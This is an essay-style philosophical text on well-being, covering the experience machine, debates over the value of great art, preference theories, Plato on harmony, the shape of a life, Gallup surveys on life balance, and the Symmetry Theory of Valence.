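In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against the hedonist's view of people like Sam. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would think it was all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. If people are right to refuse for their own sake, something other than pleasure must matter to how well their lives go.

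A hedonist can first point out that people may not be refusing to enter the machine for their own sake. A father might stay out because his children need him, even if he believes he would be better off inside. His choice shows that he cares about things besides his own well-being, which hedonists about well-being don't deny.

The hedonist can also explain why people distrust simulations. Moore himself supplied most of the explanation when he distinguished the value of true belief as a means from the value he thought it had in itself. People act on their beliefs, so false ones tend to lead to disappointment or worse. A real valley will also still be there next week if Ruth wants to see it again. Because illusions have usually turned out badly in their own lives, people may keep distrusting them even in an example where we stipulate that nothing will go wrong. They may also prefer the life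 they already have. If Ruth learned that her whole life, including her children, had been a simulation, she might well stay in it rather than wake up among strangers.

These explanations work better for choices about the future than for judgements about the past. Suppose Sam dies in his sleep that night, still believing he saw a real valley. Nothing can go wrong for him now, but many people would say that he missed something. The hedonist has to reply that they are imagining how Sam would have felt if he had found out. They may be, but someone who has considered this and still pities Sam need not give up the judgement just because the hedonist offers this explanation.

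But Sam has missed much less than someone who spends a lifetime in Nozick's machine, with no friends and none of the accomplishments he thinks he has. Moore's eternal dreamer, too, had imaginary companions as well as scenery. If a simulation contains only mountains and lasts an hour, it isn't so hard to believe that Sam gains as much as Ruth. So the experience machine is a weaker argument for the special value of appreciating beauty than for the value of love or achievement.

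### Wolf and Bramble on great art

Nobody has deceived Walter, so whatever explains people's distrust of simulations can't explain why his hour seems worse than Ruth's. The hedonist's best reply here comes from a dispute about great art. In her presidential address *Good-For-Nothings* (2011), the American philosopher Susan Wolf argued against welfarism by appealing to great works of art, music and philosophy. Bramble replied on behalf of welfarists in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*.

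Wolf considers readers who enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than George Eliot's *Middlemarch* but would be better off reading *Middlemarch*. She thinks pleasure can't explain this. She argues instead that *Middlemarch* has a value of its own, prior to any benefit, and that readers are fortunate to encounter it and understand some of that value.

Bramble doesn't commit to hedonism, but he thinks hedonists can account for the benefit. He argues that people who fully appreciate *Middlemarch* get more pleasure from it than anyone gets from a thriller, although they may not notice. A thriller's pleasures are easy to detect because it makes the heart race, while the pleasures of absorption are harder to observe and may disappear when one tries. Bramble cites one of Oliver Sacks's patients, who had hardly thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and then found his whole world poorer. He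 also says that great works give unique pleasures, while lesser works repeat much the same ones, and that a new kind of pleasure adds far more to a life than more of an old one. Purely repeated pleasures may add nothing, except by helping people get on with other things. This would explain what is wrong with the life of an oyster, or of someone who watches sitcoms every night, even if they never get bored.

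Ruth and Walter feel equally strong pleasure by stipulation, so Bramble's first point can't separate them, though it may explain why the stipulation is hard to believe. His second point can separate them. Walter has felt warm sun many times, but Ruth has never felt what this valley makes her feel, so her hour adds more to her life. But the same is true of Sam, whose pleasure is just like hers. And if Walter had grown up underground and never felt the sun before, his hour would be as new to him as hers was to her, though he would still have missed the beauty. Bramble's second point therefore ranks the original Walter below Ruth without giving any weight to the beauty he missed. It also departs from simple hedonism, since it makes the value of a pleasure depend on which other pleasures a life contains.

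Wolf also argues that most great works are superfluous to welfare. If Anthony Trollope had never written *Barchester Towers*, his readers would have read something else just as good and been no worse off overall. Wolf thinks it is still good that he wrote it, and not only because it was good for Trollope. Bramble replies that nearly every great work means more to some people than any substitute would, as the songs of Joanna Newsom do to him. This is convincing for works that people love, but perhaps less so for the five-hundredth accomplished Dutch still life. Bramble adds that a welfarist can count a work as good if it makes someone's life better in *some* way, even if another work would have done as much good in a different way. The still life would then count as good, but the standard is low, since a mediocre novel can also benefit its readers in some way of its own.

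The third argument concerns a great painting locked in a vault that will destroy itself if anyone tampers with it. Wolf agrees with welfarists that the painting isn't worth saving. But she thinks this is because it can no longer give people certain experiences, not because a work must benefit someone to have value. Bramble answers with a painting that lies buried where, as it happens, nobody will ever find it. It could give people those experiences if they dug it up, but it still doesn't seem worth preserving. He considers the view that the painting itself is valuable, but only if someone eventually experiences it. This is the conditionality reading of Moore's principle applied to art, and Bramble finds it possible but unappealing. He thinks that if the experience is necessary, the natural explanation is that the value lies in the experience.

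On Moore's own reading of the principle, the value could instead belong to the whole of a person appreciating a real painting. Neither the painting in the vault nor the same pleasure in a simulator would then have it. Anyone who adds that this whole is good for the viewer can accept welfarism and still reject hedonism. So even if Bramble is right that great art has no value beyond the good it does people, that good may be more than pleasure.

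### Wanting the real thing

A preference theorist can explain why Ruth does better than Sam without giving beauty or truth any value of its own. Most people who travel to see a valley want to see a real one, and only Ruth gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, defends a preference theory on which people benefit only if they are aware that what they wanted has happened. He added this condition because of cases like that of a man who hopes his exiled uncle is happy and healthy, and is right, but will never know it. Ruth meets the condition. Sam doesn't get his wish to see a real valley, but he still benefits somewhat from enjoying his experience, because Heathwood thinks that to enjoy an experience is to want it while having it.

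This ranking depends on what Sam wants. If he cares only about how the valley looks, he does as well as Ruth. That may be the right result for someone who chose the simulator because it was cheaper than the train, but the original Sam would probably be upset to learn the truth.

If Walter is completely indifferent to beauty, he loses nothing by missing it. Heathwood uses the example of Charlie to argue for verdicts like this one. Charlie reads in a philosophy journal that freedom is good for people, so he moves to a state with higher speed limits. He never wants to drive faster, and he gets nothing else he wants from the move. Charlie concludes that he is no better off, and Heathwood agrees. Heathwood thinks one could construct a similar case for anything supposed to be good for people regardless of their attitude to it.

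But appreciation, as Moore understands it, rules out such a case. Charlie can have freedom without caring about it, but nobody can appreciate a valley and be unmoved by it, because appreciation includes feeling. Lovett and Riedener use this point to answer the charge that their theory ignores how people feel about their own lives. On their view, someone who stares at the *Last Supper* and finds it ugly isn't in contact with its beauty, because he doesn't experience that beauty. Reichlin finds such replies incomplete. He points out that friendship involves wanting one's friend to be happy, but a person may have a friendship he never wanted. Likewise, a strict ascetic might find the valley moving and wish that he didn't. Heathwood could say that the ascetic benefits in one way and loses in another, which seems about right.

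So the real disagreement is about Walter, who doesn't have the good. Reichlin thinks most people who don't value such a good will come to value it once they experience it. Ruth might show Walter what to look for, and he would probably be glad if she did. A preference theorist could try to account for this by counting what Walter would want if he were fully informed, but Heathwood rejects that move. He says a better-informed Walter might prefer caviar and experimental music, but the actual Walter likes peanuts and baseball, and those are what benefit him. On this view, Ruth would be giving Walter a new desire and then satisfying it, and he was not missing out before.

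Whether that is believable may depend on whom we compare Walter with. A cow on the ridge could be as warm and contented as he is, and just as oblivious to the view. Bramble thinks it is bad for cows that they can't appreciate art and music, but most people don't feel sorry for cows for that reason. They are more likely to feel sorry for a man who could have seen the valley's beauty and didn't. A preference theorist will say that these people are imagining a Walter who would mind. An objective list theorist will say that Walter missed something good that was within his reach, even if he doesn't mind.

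### Hedonism about beauty and hedonism about lives

Philosophers also use "hedonism" for a view about what makes an object aesthetically valuable, which is distinct from hedonism about well-being, a view about what is good for a person. Peacocke (2020), in *Let's be Liberal*, defines aesthetic hedonism as the view that an object's aesthetic value depends entirely on the distinctive pleasure of a correct and complete experience of its sensory features. Riggle, in *Aesthetic Value and the Practice of Aesthetic Valuing*, says this view is so dominant that dictionaries of philosophy give it as the definition of aesthetic value.

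Someone can accept aesthetic hedonism without hedonism about well-being, or the reverse. An aesthetic hedonist might say that the valley's value as something to look at depends on the pleasure it can give, and that knowledge and friendship, as well as pleasure, matter to Ruth's life. A hedonist about well-being might reject aesthetic hedonism because of works like Anselm Kiefer's *Seraphim* (1984), which shows a snake at the foot of a ladder in thick paint, straw and some burnt materials. Kiefer was depicting the Nazis' perverted belief in salvation by fire. Peacocke argues that a correct experience of the painting offers little pleasure, and that pleasure would be out of place. She still thinks it has great aesthetic value, because it gives viewers an understanding of that horror that no description could. On her view, which she calls liberalism, any distinctive value of the experience can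 count towards the value of the object. A hedonist about well-being can agree with her about the painting and add that an hour in front of it does the viewer no good in itself, though it may make the viewer kinder afterwards.

Sam's case also shows how the two views differ. James Shelley objected that, on theories like Peacocke's, a drug that caused the same experience as a great portrait would have to have the same aesthetic value as the portrait. Peacocke replies that the drug has no such value because the experience isn't of the drug's own colour, shape or smell. The same reply applies to the wires and processors in Sam's simulator. But it doesn't settle whether Sam's pleasure is any less good for him than Ruth's is for her.

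Riggle thinks both sides in aesthetics have concentrated too much on what individuals get out of looking or listening. He proposes that aesthetic value is whatever is worth engaging with in a social practice in which people share what they find beautiful, imitate it and express themselves through it. On his view, Ruth's attempt to show Walter the valley would be part of what aesthetic value is for, not just a way of passing on a private pleasure.

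The two kinds of hedonism are independent, but aesthetic hedonism is still a problem for Lovett and Riedener. They say that Ruth's pleasure benefits her partly because it puts her in contact with another good, the valley's beauty. If that beauty is good only because of the pleasure it gives, they have counted her pleasure twice. So they need to explain why beauty is good without appealing to how much people enjoy it.

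## Balance and shape within a life

The valley Ruth admired lay outside her, so its beauty could benefit her only through her contact with it. But a life has parts, such as desires, activities and years, that can fit together well or badly. If harmony is good in itself, perhaps a person benefits from the harmony of her own life even if she never admires it.

### Plato's ordered soul

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that being just is good for a man even if everyone thinks he is unjust and treats him accordingly. Socrates answers by dividing the soul into reason, which wants to know the truth; spirit, which cares about honour and gets angry; and appetite, which wants food, drink, sex and money. He tells the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses lying near the public executioner. Leontius wanted to look and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. In the end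 he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursing his eyes.

In a just person, reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite accepts the arrangement. Socrates compares the three parts to the low, middle and high notes of a scale, tuned together. He calls this condition the health of the soul, and thinks life isn't worth living without it, however rich or powerful one is.

Someone could perhaps organise his soul just as well around a bad goal. Plato describes a miser who keeps most of his desires in check because indulging them would cost money. The miser looks self-controlled, but Plato denies that his soul is in harmony, because he restrains his desires by force and fear instead of persuasion. This is probably true of many misers, but a miser who had lost all wish to spend money seems possible, and he would have no such desires to restrain. Plato could say that this man's reason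 serves the wrong end, but then an ordered soul is good partly because of what it aims at, not only because its parts agree.

Plato also thought that an ordered soul makes life pleasant. Later in the *Republic*, Socrates calculates, perhaps not quite seriously, that the philosopher-king's life is 729 times as pleasant as the tyrant's. A hedonist who believed this could recommend everything Plato recommends. They would disagree only about whether a tyrant who enjoyed his life as much as the philosopher would have as good a life, and Plato didn't believe such a tyrant could exist.

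### Honey and water

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks whether the good for human beings is pleasure or knowledge. He first imagines someone who has the greatest pleasures but no memory, thought or belief. This person couldn't remember having enjoyed anything or realise that he was enjoying himself now, and Socrates says he would be living the life of a shellfish. Socrates then imagines someone who knows everything but feels neither pleasure nor pain. He concludes that nobody would choose either life, so the best life must mix pleasure and knowledge, and he compares this mixture to a drink of honey and water.

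Socrates lets every kind of knowledge into the mixture, but only some pleasures, such as those of learning, of pure colours and sounds, and of being healthy. He keeps out the most intense pleasures because they disturb people's thinking. He says a mixture without measure and proportion ruins both its ingredients and itself. In his final ranking of goods, measure comes first, proportion and beauty second, and intelligence third, while the pure pleasures come only fifth.

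Plato's shellfish argument shows at most that the best life needs both knowledge and pleasure. Someone who thinks both are good can say that the mixed life is better just because it contains both. To rank measure above knowledge and pleasure, Plato needs a reason to think that the right proportion adds value of its own. He excludes the intense pleasures because they damage thinking, which doesn't give him that reason.

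### The well-rounded life

Thomas Hurka defended a modern version of the mixed life in the 1980s. He argued that the worth of one good compared with another depends on how much of each a person already has. Someone who knows a great deal but has achieved little would gain more from an achievement than from further knowledge. So, other things equal, people should aim to be well-rounded.

Suppose one life contains 10 units of knowledge and none of achievement, and another contains 5 of each. If we add the units, the lives are equally good. But perhaps each good has diminishing returns, so that the tenth unit of knowledge is worth less than the first. If the value of each good is the square root of its units, the first life scores √10 + √0, or about 3.16, and the second scores √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

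The second life scores higher, but its balance adds no value of its own. Each good contributes an amount that depends only on how much of that good there is, and the specialist scores lower because she took all her units from one good, where each additional unit added less value. If specializing had brought her 25 units of knowledge, her life would score 5, which is higher than the second life's score.

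Showing that balance matters in itself requires a case where the same gain in one good is worth more or less depending on the amount of the other. The table compares four lives, and its last column subtracts 0.1 for each unit of difference between the two goods.

| Knowledge | Achievement | Sum of square roots | With a penalty for imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
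| 4 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 6.0 |

Suppose that Ann has 4 units of achievement and Ben has 9, and each goes from 4 units of knowledge to 9. On the square-root view, they both gain 1. If imbalance is bad in itself, Ann gains only 0.5, because her life has become less balanced, while Ben gains 1.5, because his has become more balanced. The question is whether Ben benefits more than Ann from learning the same things. Many people will be inclined to say yes, but they may be assuming that Ben will use his knowledge more than Ann does, or enjoy it more, and the example has to rule that out.

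Even if Ben does gain more, balance may not be the reason. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), points out that two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, but an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two are worth separately. Knowledge and achievement may likewise enhance each other, in which case more of either would never make a life worse. With a penalty for imbalance, it could. Once Ann has 25 units of knowledge, the next unit adds less than 0.1 by itself and subtracts 0.1 for imbalance, so learning something new would leave her slightly worse off if nothing else in her life changed. I suspect that hardly anyone believes this, which makes it more likely that people who praise well-rounded lives are responding to diminishing returns or to goods that enhance each other.

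Comparing amounts of different goods also raises a problem about units. A life with 5 units each of knowledge and achievement is balanced only if a unit of knowledge is as large as a unit of achievement. If we measured achievement in units half the size, the same life would contain 5 units of knowledge and 10 of achievement.

### Improving and declining lives

A life can also be well or badly arranged over time. Velleman compares two imagined lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth, goes through struggles in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disasters and a miserable old age. For every moment in one life there is an equally good moment in the other. If we score four periods of each life, the first might go 2, 4, 6, 8 and the second 8, 6, 4, 2. Both total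 20, but Velleman thinks most people would consider the first life better.

Hersch and Weltman use "atomism" for the view that a person's well-being at each moment is basic and the order of the moments doesn't matter. On this view, a life that gets better and a life that gets worse are equally good if they contain the same total well-being. An atomist may suspect that people who prefer the improving life don't really accept that the totals are equal, and are imagining that adults' joys and miseries are more extreme than children's. Velleman doubts this, because these people usually say they prefer that life because it gets better. He also thinks atomism oddly implies that a person can be "fifteen years to the good" by the end of her childhood, which no one reading her biography would conclude from the early chapters.

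That last point seems weaker to anyone not already convinced. A happy childhood may not guarantee a good life, but if a woman's later years go badly, her friends might well say that at least she had fifteen happy years as a child.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks what would best explain the view that lives are better when well-being slopes upwards. One simple explanation, suggested by Michael Slote, is that goods count for more when they come late. Velleman replies by imagining a politician who will have ten years of success and can choose only whether to have them in his thirties or his fifties. He thinks the politician would be more or less indifferent to the timing, but would care whether success came at the end of a long climb or just before a fall.

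Velleman thinks the way events in a life relate to one another matters more than the slope of its well-being. Suppose the politician struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. His well-being could follow the same curve either way, but high office would reward his efforts, whereas the lottery would make them unnecessary. Similarly, a couple may go through ten bad years and then become happy together, or divorce and each become just as happy with someone else. Velleman thinks the bad years do less damage to a life in the first case, because they led to something.

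A preference theorist might say that the couple who stay together get what they wanted. Velleman answers by supposing that throughout the bad years the husband wanted just as strongly to start again with another woman, but never acted on that desire. Either ending then satisfies one of his old desires and frustrates the other, yet Velleman still prefers the ending in which the husband's efforts pay off. But the husband may also have wanted his efforts to pay off, and only one ending satisfies that desire. Velleman replies that he would prefer this ending for himself even if he imagined a life in which he lacked that desire.

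If Velleman is right, we can't calculate how good a life was from its curve, because lives with the same curve can differ in value. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find harmony in the numbers. It's also unclear which numbers would be harmonious. Velleman notes that Amartya Sen favoured equality among the moments of a life, which would rank a steady 5, 5, 5, 5 above both the rising and the falling life, while other people prefer great joys and sorrows to steady contentment.

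### Better story or better life

Perhaps people who prefer the improving life are judging it as a story. Levine, in *happiness over the course of life*, says that the declining life, written down, would be a tragedy, while the improving one would have a happy ending. He asks whether the person with the improving life really has more welfare. On one view he describes, she doesn't, because if people feel happier when things are looking up, an accurate count of their happiness already includes this, and adding something for the upward slope would count it twice.

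Velleman insists that he means how well the life goes for the person living it, not how good a story it makes. The two can differ. *King Lear* is a magnificent story about a life that ends terribly, and a life of constant contentment would make a dull novel. If people were simply choosing the better story, many of them should choose the life that declines. This counts against the crudest form of the objection. But a liking for happy endings is also a taste in stories, and it could influence people who sincerely believe they are judging someone's welfare.

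We can separate the two by adding a period to the end of a life. Suppose the successive periods of a woman's life have been worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, and she can now either die painlessly or live through another worth 5. The extra years would be good but not as good as the last, so her life would no longer rise steadily to its end. Most people in her position would surely take the years. Velleman can agree that they would usually be right, because a quiet retirement is often a fitting end to a story. But he also holds that deciding when to die is like deciding how to end a story, and that someone may rationally refuse a few more good weeks or months. People who do refuse often have other reasons, such as not wanting to be a burden or to have their children watch them decline. Without those reasons, the refusal looks more like something good for her biography than something good for her.

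Velleman limits the value of a life's shape to creatures that can care how their lives go as a whole. He thinks a cow can't benefit from the order in which good and bad things happen to it, because it can't care about such sequences. So on his view, a fit between the parts of a life isn't enough to make their order good, which brings him closer to preference theorists than his marriage example suggests.

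The strongest reason to think that shape benefits the person comes from misfortune. Velleman points out that if the value of a life were a sum of the good and bad in it, a lesson of equal value from any source would make up for a tragedy just as well, and someone told to learn from hers could reasonably reply that she would rather read a book. People don't think this way, and Velleman's explanation is that learning from a misfortune redeems it. This resembles what Chisholm called defeat, and it meets part of Adams's condition, since the person who suffers is also the one whose life the suffering improves. Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, relies on this kind of redemption to answer pessimists who think that the suffering in most lives outweighs the good, though it can help only people who live long enough for their suffering to be redeemed.

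### Andrée's balloon

The Swedish engineer S. A. Andrée set off for the North Pole by balloon in 1897 with two companions. They came down on the ice after a few days, and all three died trying to get back. The crew of a Norwegian ship found Andrée's diary by chance in 1930. In *Quality of Life and Motorcycles*, Egonsson thinks that the way Andrée faced disaster, and even the failure itself, had a kind of grandeur, which Egonsson counts as aesthetic. He claims that this grandeur made Andrée's life more valuable for Andrée himself.

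This is different from saying that appreciating beauty is good for people. *The aesthetic life* (2025) draws the same distinction and asks whether a person can benefit from the fact that her own life has aesthetic value. A woman who spends every evening at the opera may lead a shapeless life, and Andrée needn't have found anything beautiful on the ice for his life to have aesthetic value. The paper argues that the answer bears on objective list theories and on theories that give weight to a life's narrative. An objective list theorist who already counts awareness of beauty as a good would need a further item for living beautifully. Egonsson proposes adding one, and says it would count whether or not the person knew that her life had this quality.

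Egonsson admits that many philosophers would accept that Andrée's story is beautiful and deny that its beauty did Andrée any good. On their view it is like a mountain, which other people may enjoy looking at. His only evidence against them is envy. He says we can envy people with tragic and elevated lives, for purely selfish reasons, while knowing that we are much better off than they were. He makes a similar case for riding a motorcycle, which can be worth choosing over a car that is cheaper, more comfortable and would make one happier. (He later added a note saying that he had discovered the pleasures of owning a car.)

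Envy is weak evidence, because people envy others for being admirable as well as for being well off. A coward may wish he had Andrée's courage without thinking that it made Andrée any better off in his last weeks. Big Think's *What Is the Good Life?* suggests that the coward may be admiring a performance. It holds that people value a well-lived life as a response to the challenge of having a life to lead, and not for the finished narrative, which fiction could supply just as well. If so, the good in Andrée's last weeks lay in how he behaved. It would have been just as good if the balloon had crashed in a muddy field near Stockholm and he had behaved as bravely there, though the story would have been much less beautiful.

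What people want for those they love is a better test than envy. Nils Strindberg, one of Andrée's companions, was engaged when he died on the ice at twenty-five. His fiancée might have been proud of him and glad to hear that he died bravely, but it is hard to imagine her thinking that the grandeur of the expedition compensated *him* for his death. If she wouldn't think this, the beauty of the story seems to benefit other people rather than him.

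Egonsson could reply that she is thinking about how Strindberg fared, and that faring well isn't all that matters for a person. He prefers the term "life quality" because he thinks a life full of suffering and failure can have value for someone who is not faring well at all. But the value still has to be *for Andrée*, or it is just the impersonal value that Egonsson's critics accept. Egonsson believes Andrée would have agreed with him. He says his argument doesn't depend on this, but it would be more convincing if it did. If Andrée wanted above all to live a grand life and knew he was doing so, a preference theorist can say that he got something he wanted, along with a great deal he didn't.

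In *A Valuable and Meaningful Individual Life*, Shand (2011) takes a similar approach to lives in general. He compares a life to a work of art, in which everything depends on the particular parts and how they are put together, but he thinks the only judge who really matters is the person living it. For example, a prisoner in solitary confinement may find his life worth living because he is training cockroaches, and a woman who went blind overnight missed watching her dog more than anything else. Shand concludes that there can be no general recipe for a good life, any more than for a good painting. He would presumably not object to a specialist who never wanted to be well-rounded, or to someone who was happiest at twenty and didn't mind. This view is humane, but it means giving up the idea that harmony in a life is good for people whether they care about it or not.

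### Asking people whether their lives are in balance

In 2020, the polling company Gallup added questions about balance to its World Poll. *Balance and harmony in the Gallup World Poll* (Lomas, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022) describes how interviewers first tested the wording on about ten people in each of seven countries. One draft asked whether people felt their life was in harmony. Some took this to mean having a good family or avoiding conflict, and most of the Japanese respondents found it hard to answer because they couldn't tell what their lives were supposed to be in harmony *with*. The team dropped the draft and asked instead whether people felt that, in general, "the various aspects of your life are in balance".

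People understood this better, but they interpreted it in different ways. About half took it to mean having enough time for everything important to them. Several took it to mean a balance of good and bad things, which sounds more like a sum than a harmony. In Lebanon, some people thought of strikes and unrest.

The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* (2022) found that 90.4% of people in Finland and Malta said their lives were in balance, compared with 20.2% in Zimbabwe. The average was 81.0% in a group of rich Western countries and 71.2% in East Asia, despite the importance of harmony in Confucian thought. People in richer countries generally reported more balance, which had a correlation of 0.69 with GDP per person.

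The survey also asked people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. In an analysis of 95,182 people in 113 countries, those who reported balance placed themselves 0.37 points higher than those who didn't, after the researchers allowed for income, health, friends, enjoyment, worry and other factors. The difference was 0.46 points for feeling at peace with one's life and 0.57 for having friends to count on. But adding balance, peace and the three related questions to the analysis raised the share of variation in ladder ratings that it explained only from 25% to 26%.

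In 2021, Gallup replaced its yes-or-no question about balance with one asking how often people felt that their lives were in balance: always, often, rarely or never. Mehanna and Lomas (2022), in *One in Three Worldwide Lack Balance in Life*, report that 34% of adults across 122 countries said rarely or never. Because the answer options had changed, this result can't show whether balance had become more or less common since 2020. The 2022 version introduced the word "harmony", asking how often people's thoughts and feelings were in harmony and how often they were in harmony with those around them. The second of these questions concerns a person's fit with others, not the order within her own life.

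These surveys are good evidence that nearly everywhere, people who feel balanced tend to think well of their lives, but they are much weaker evidence that balance is good in itself. The 0.37 points do little to show that balance matters apart from pleasure. A hedonist should expect balance to make no further difference once pleasure is equal, but the researchers allowed for enjoyment only by asking whether people had experienced it the day before, which leaves plenty of pleasure uncounted. And someone who is satisfied with her life for any reason may be more inclined to say that its aspects are in balance. According to the appendix to the World Happiness Report chapter, people who were satisfied with their freedom were 27% more likely to report balance, other things equal, and the unemployed were 10% less likely. Losing a job can unbalance a life, but it is also bad in other ways, which may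 partly explain why the unemployed report less balance.

The 2020 survey had no question about whether people *wanted* balance. In the closest question, 74.3% preferred a calm life to an exciting one, but a calm life may be just as lopsided. A more useful survey would include descriptions of people like Ann and Ben and have respondents judge which of them gained more.

Even then, people could only report how things seemed to them. The team partly recognised this in 2022, when it removed the word "feel" from the question about balance because a life can be in balance without feeling that way. Plato would have said that a life can also feel balanced when it is not. His contented miser, for example, would probably answer "always" if asked how often his thoughts and feelings were in harmony.

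## The Symmetry Theory of Valence: pleasure as harmony

Plato's miser might be wrong about whether his soul is in order, but he could hardly be wrong about whether he feels contented. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Johnson proposed that feeling contented is itself a kind of order. Defenders of this hypothesis now call it the Symmetry Theory of Valence, where valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. The book inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit group that studies consciousness, two years later, according to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*.

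If Johnson is right, hedonists and admirers of harmony are often praising the same thing. His theory might also explain why the widow's grief was terrible even though it seemed richly unified.

### Symmetry in an experience

Johnson assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object that matches it feature for feature. He proposes that the symmetry of this object corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves an object unchanged. A square has eight: four rotations (counting the one that doesn't move it) and four reflections. A non-square rectangle has four, and a scribble usually has only the one that doesn't move it. Johnson's object would be far more complicated than a square, and nobody knows what it looks like.

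QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* compares an experience to a canvas on which the brain paints, and treats pleasantness as a property of the whole painting. This is meant to explain why a restless person can find lying on a beach unpleasant, and why a catchy song and an absorbing problem, each enjoyable alone, may go badly together. QRI presents the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious being.

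Johnson arrived at symmetry by elimination and admits he couldn't deduce it. Pleasantness seems to pervade a whole experience, and it seems simple and important, so he looked for a mathematical property with the same features. Music gave him further hints. Babies of two and four months already respond to consonance, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing one. He doubts that social bonding explains all the pleasure people take in music, and suspects that evolution used some deeper law about experience.

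### What the theory assumes

QRI lists the first four of these assumptions, and the rest come from Johnson's book.

| Assumption | Support apart from the theory itself |
|---|---|
| 1. Consciousness is a real feature of the world, not a loose way of talking | Many philosophers agree, but some don't |
| 2. Physics describes the causal behaviour of everything, including consciousness | Many philosophers agree, but some don't |
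| 3. A mathematical object matches each experience feature for feature | **None**: nobody has produced such an object |
| 4. This object has a rich and regular structure | Some: colours and positions in space are related in orderly ways |
| 5. Every experience has a definite degree of pleasantness | Some: people compare experiences all the time |
| 6. Pleasantness corresponds to a simple property of the whole object | **None** |
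| 7. That property is symmetry | **None**, beyond hints such as the ones from music |
| 8. Symmetry in brain activity roughly matches symmetry in the object | **None** |

Johnson defends the third assumption by pointing out that science has often quantified things that once seemed unmeasurable. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that we will succeed. He defends the fifth by saying that people behave as if some experiences are better than others. They do, but they only need to be able to rank many experiences to behave this way, and that doesn't require every experience to have an exact score. For example, a woman at a good concert who has just broken up with her boyfriend may not be able to say how pleasant her evening is.

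The sixth assumption is easy to overlook. If an experience and an object have the same structure, they share all their structural features. But pleasantness may only *seem* simple to the person who feels it. The taste of coffee can seem simple too, and that gives little reason to expect a simple equation for it.

### From mathematics to brain waves

Because nobody can write down the object, the theory's defenders have to measure something else. QRI turned to a method that the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy and her colleagues developed. Researchers first map the long-distance connections in a brain and calculate the patterns in which a network with those connections would naturally vibrate, much as a guitar string has its own set of tones. They then describe the activity in a brain scan as a mixture of these patterns and work out how strong each one is.

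QRI added a way to score the mixture as if it were music. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz explained why two notes a semitone apart sound rough. If one vibrates 440 times a second and the other 466 times, they drift in and out of step 26 times a second, and the listener hears a harsh flutter. Notes an octave apart, at 440 and 880, line up and produce no flutter. QRI's method compares the brain's patterns in pairs, calculates how much each pair would clash or agree, and adds up the results to estimate the consonance, dissonance and noise in the whole brain. The theory predicts more consonance in pleasant states, more dissonance in unpleasant ones, and more noise in neutral ones.

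This argument has two weaknesses. The usual brain scanners track blood flow, which changes over seconds, so they can't directly show whether two fast rhythms are in step, and researchers have to infer this from the shapes of the patterns. The comparison with music is also looser than it seems. Close notes sound rough partly because the human ear can't separate them, and the brain's rhythms don't pass through an ear. A defender can rightly reply that the clash breaks the symmetry of the combined wave whether or not anyone hears it. But if that symmetry is what matters, the roughness of a semitone gives little reason to expect a clash in the brain to be unpleasant.

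### Pleasure centres as tuning knobs

Neuroscientists know that activity in small regions of the brain, often called pleasure centres, correlates with feeling good. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, says that this correlation doesn't explain what pleasure is. He adopts Johnson's suggestion that these regions work like tuning knobs. A large grid of clocks, each linked only to its neighbours, will usually synchronise in patches, but a few long-distance links can synchronise the whole grid. Gómez-Emilsson, who is QRI's president, thinks that active pleasure centres similarly bring the brain into large-scale harmony, and that this harmony is what feels good.

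This leads to the theory's most distinctive prediction, that pleasure could occur without activity in the pleasure centres, and that activity there could occur without pleasure. Scientists would call this a double dissociation.

| Pleasure centres | Large-scale harmony | Prediction of the symmetry theory | Prediction if the pleasure centres produce pleasure in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Present | Pleasant | Pleasant |
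| Active | Blocked | Not pleasant | Pleasant |
| Inhibited | Induced from outside | Pleasant | Not pleasant |
| Inhibited | Absent | Not pleasant | Not pleasant |

Only the middle two rows can decide between the theories. The second would be hard to interpret, because anything strong enough to prevent harmony across a whole brain might also leave the person confused or barely conscious, and a confused person may report no pleasure for many reasons. The third row would be more impressive. If a man whose pleasure centres were inactive felt wonderful whenever a machine brought his brain into harmony, most existing accounts of pleasure would be hard to defend. But harmony might still cause his pleasure through some other mechanism that the experiment left intact, so even this result wouldn't prove that the harmony *is* the pleasure.

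### The evidence so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the double dissociation or any other direct test of the theory, although Johnson proposed three tests in his book years ago.

1. A pleasant brain state should be more compressible than an unpleasant one, other things equal, meaning that a shorter description captures it fully.
2. Magnetic pulses to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, should feel much better in harmonious rhythms than in slightly mistuned ones.
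3. Electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve through the ear should feel best when it is synchronised with harmonious music.

The second proposal is bold because the two versions it compares differ so little. Johnson's harmonious version combines pulses at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cycles a second and so on up to 148, and his mistuned version uses 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99, ending at 147.93. No frequency shifts by more than 0.07 cycles a second, so each rhythm takes at least 14 seconds to drift by a full cycle, and the two versions are almost identical for the first second. If people reliably found one of them far more pleasant, the result would be hard to explain with rival theories. But if they felt no difference, a defender could easily say that the mistuning was too slight or that the pulses never reached the thalamus.

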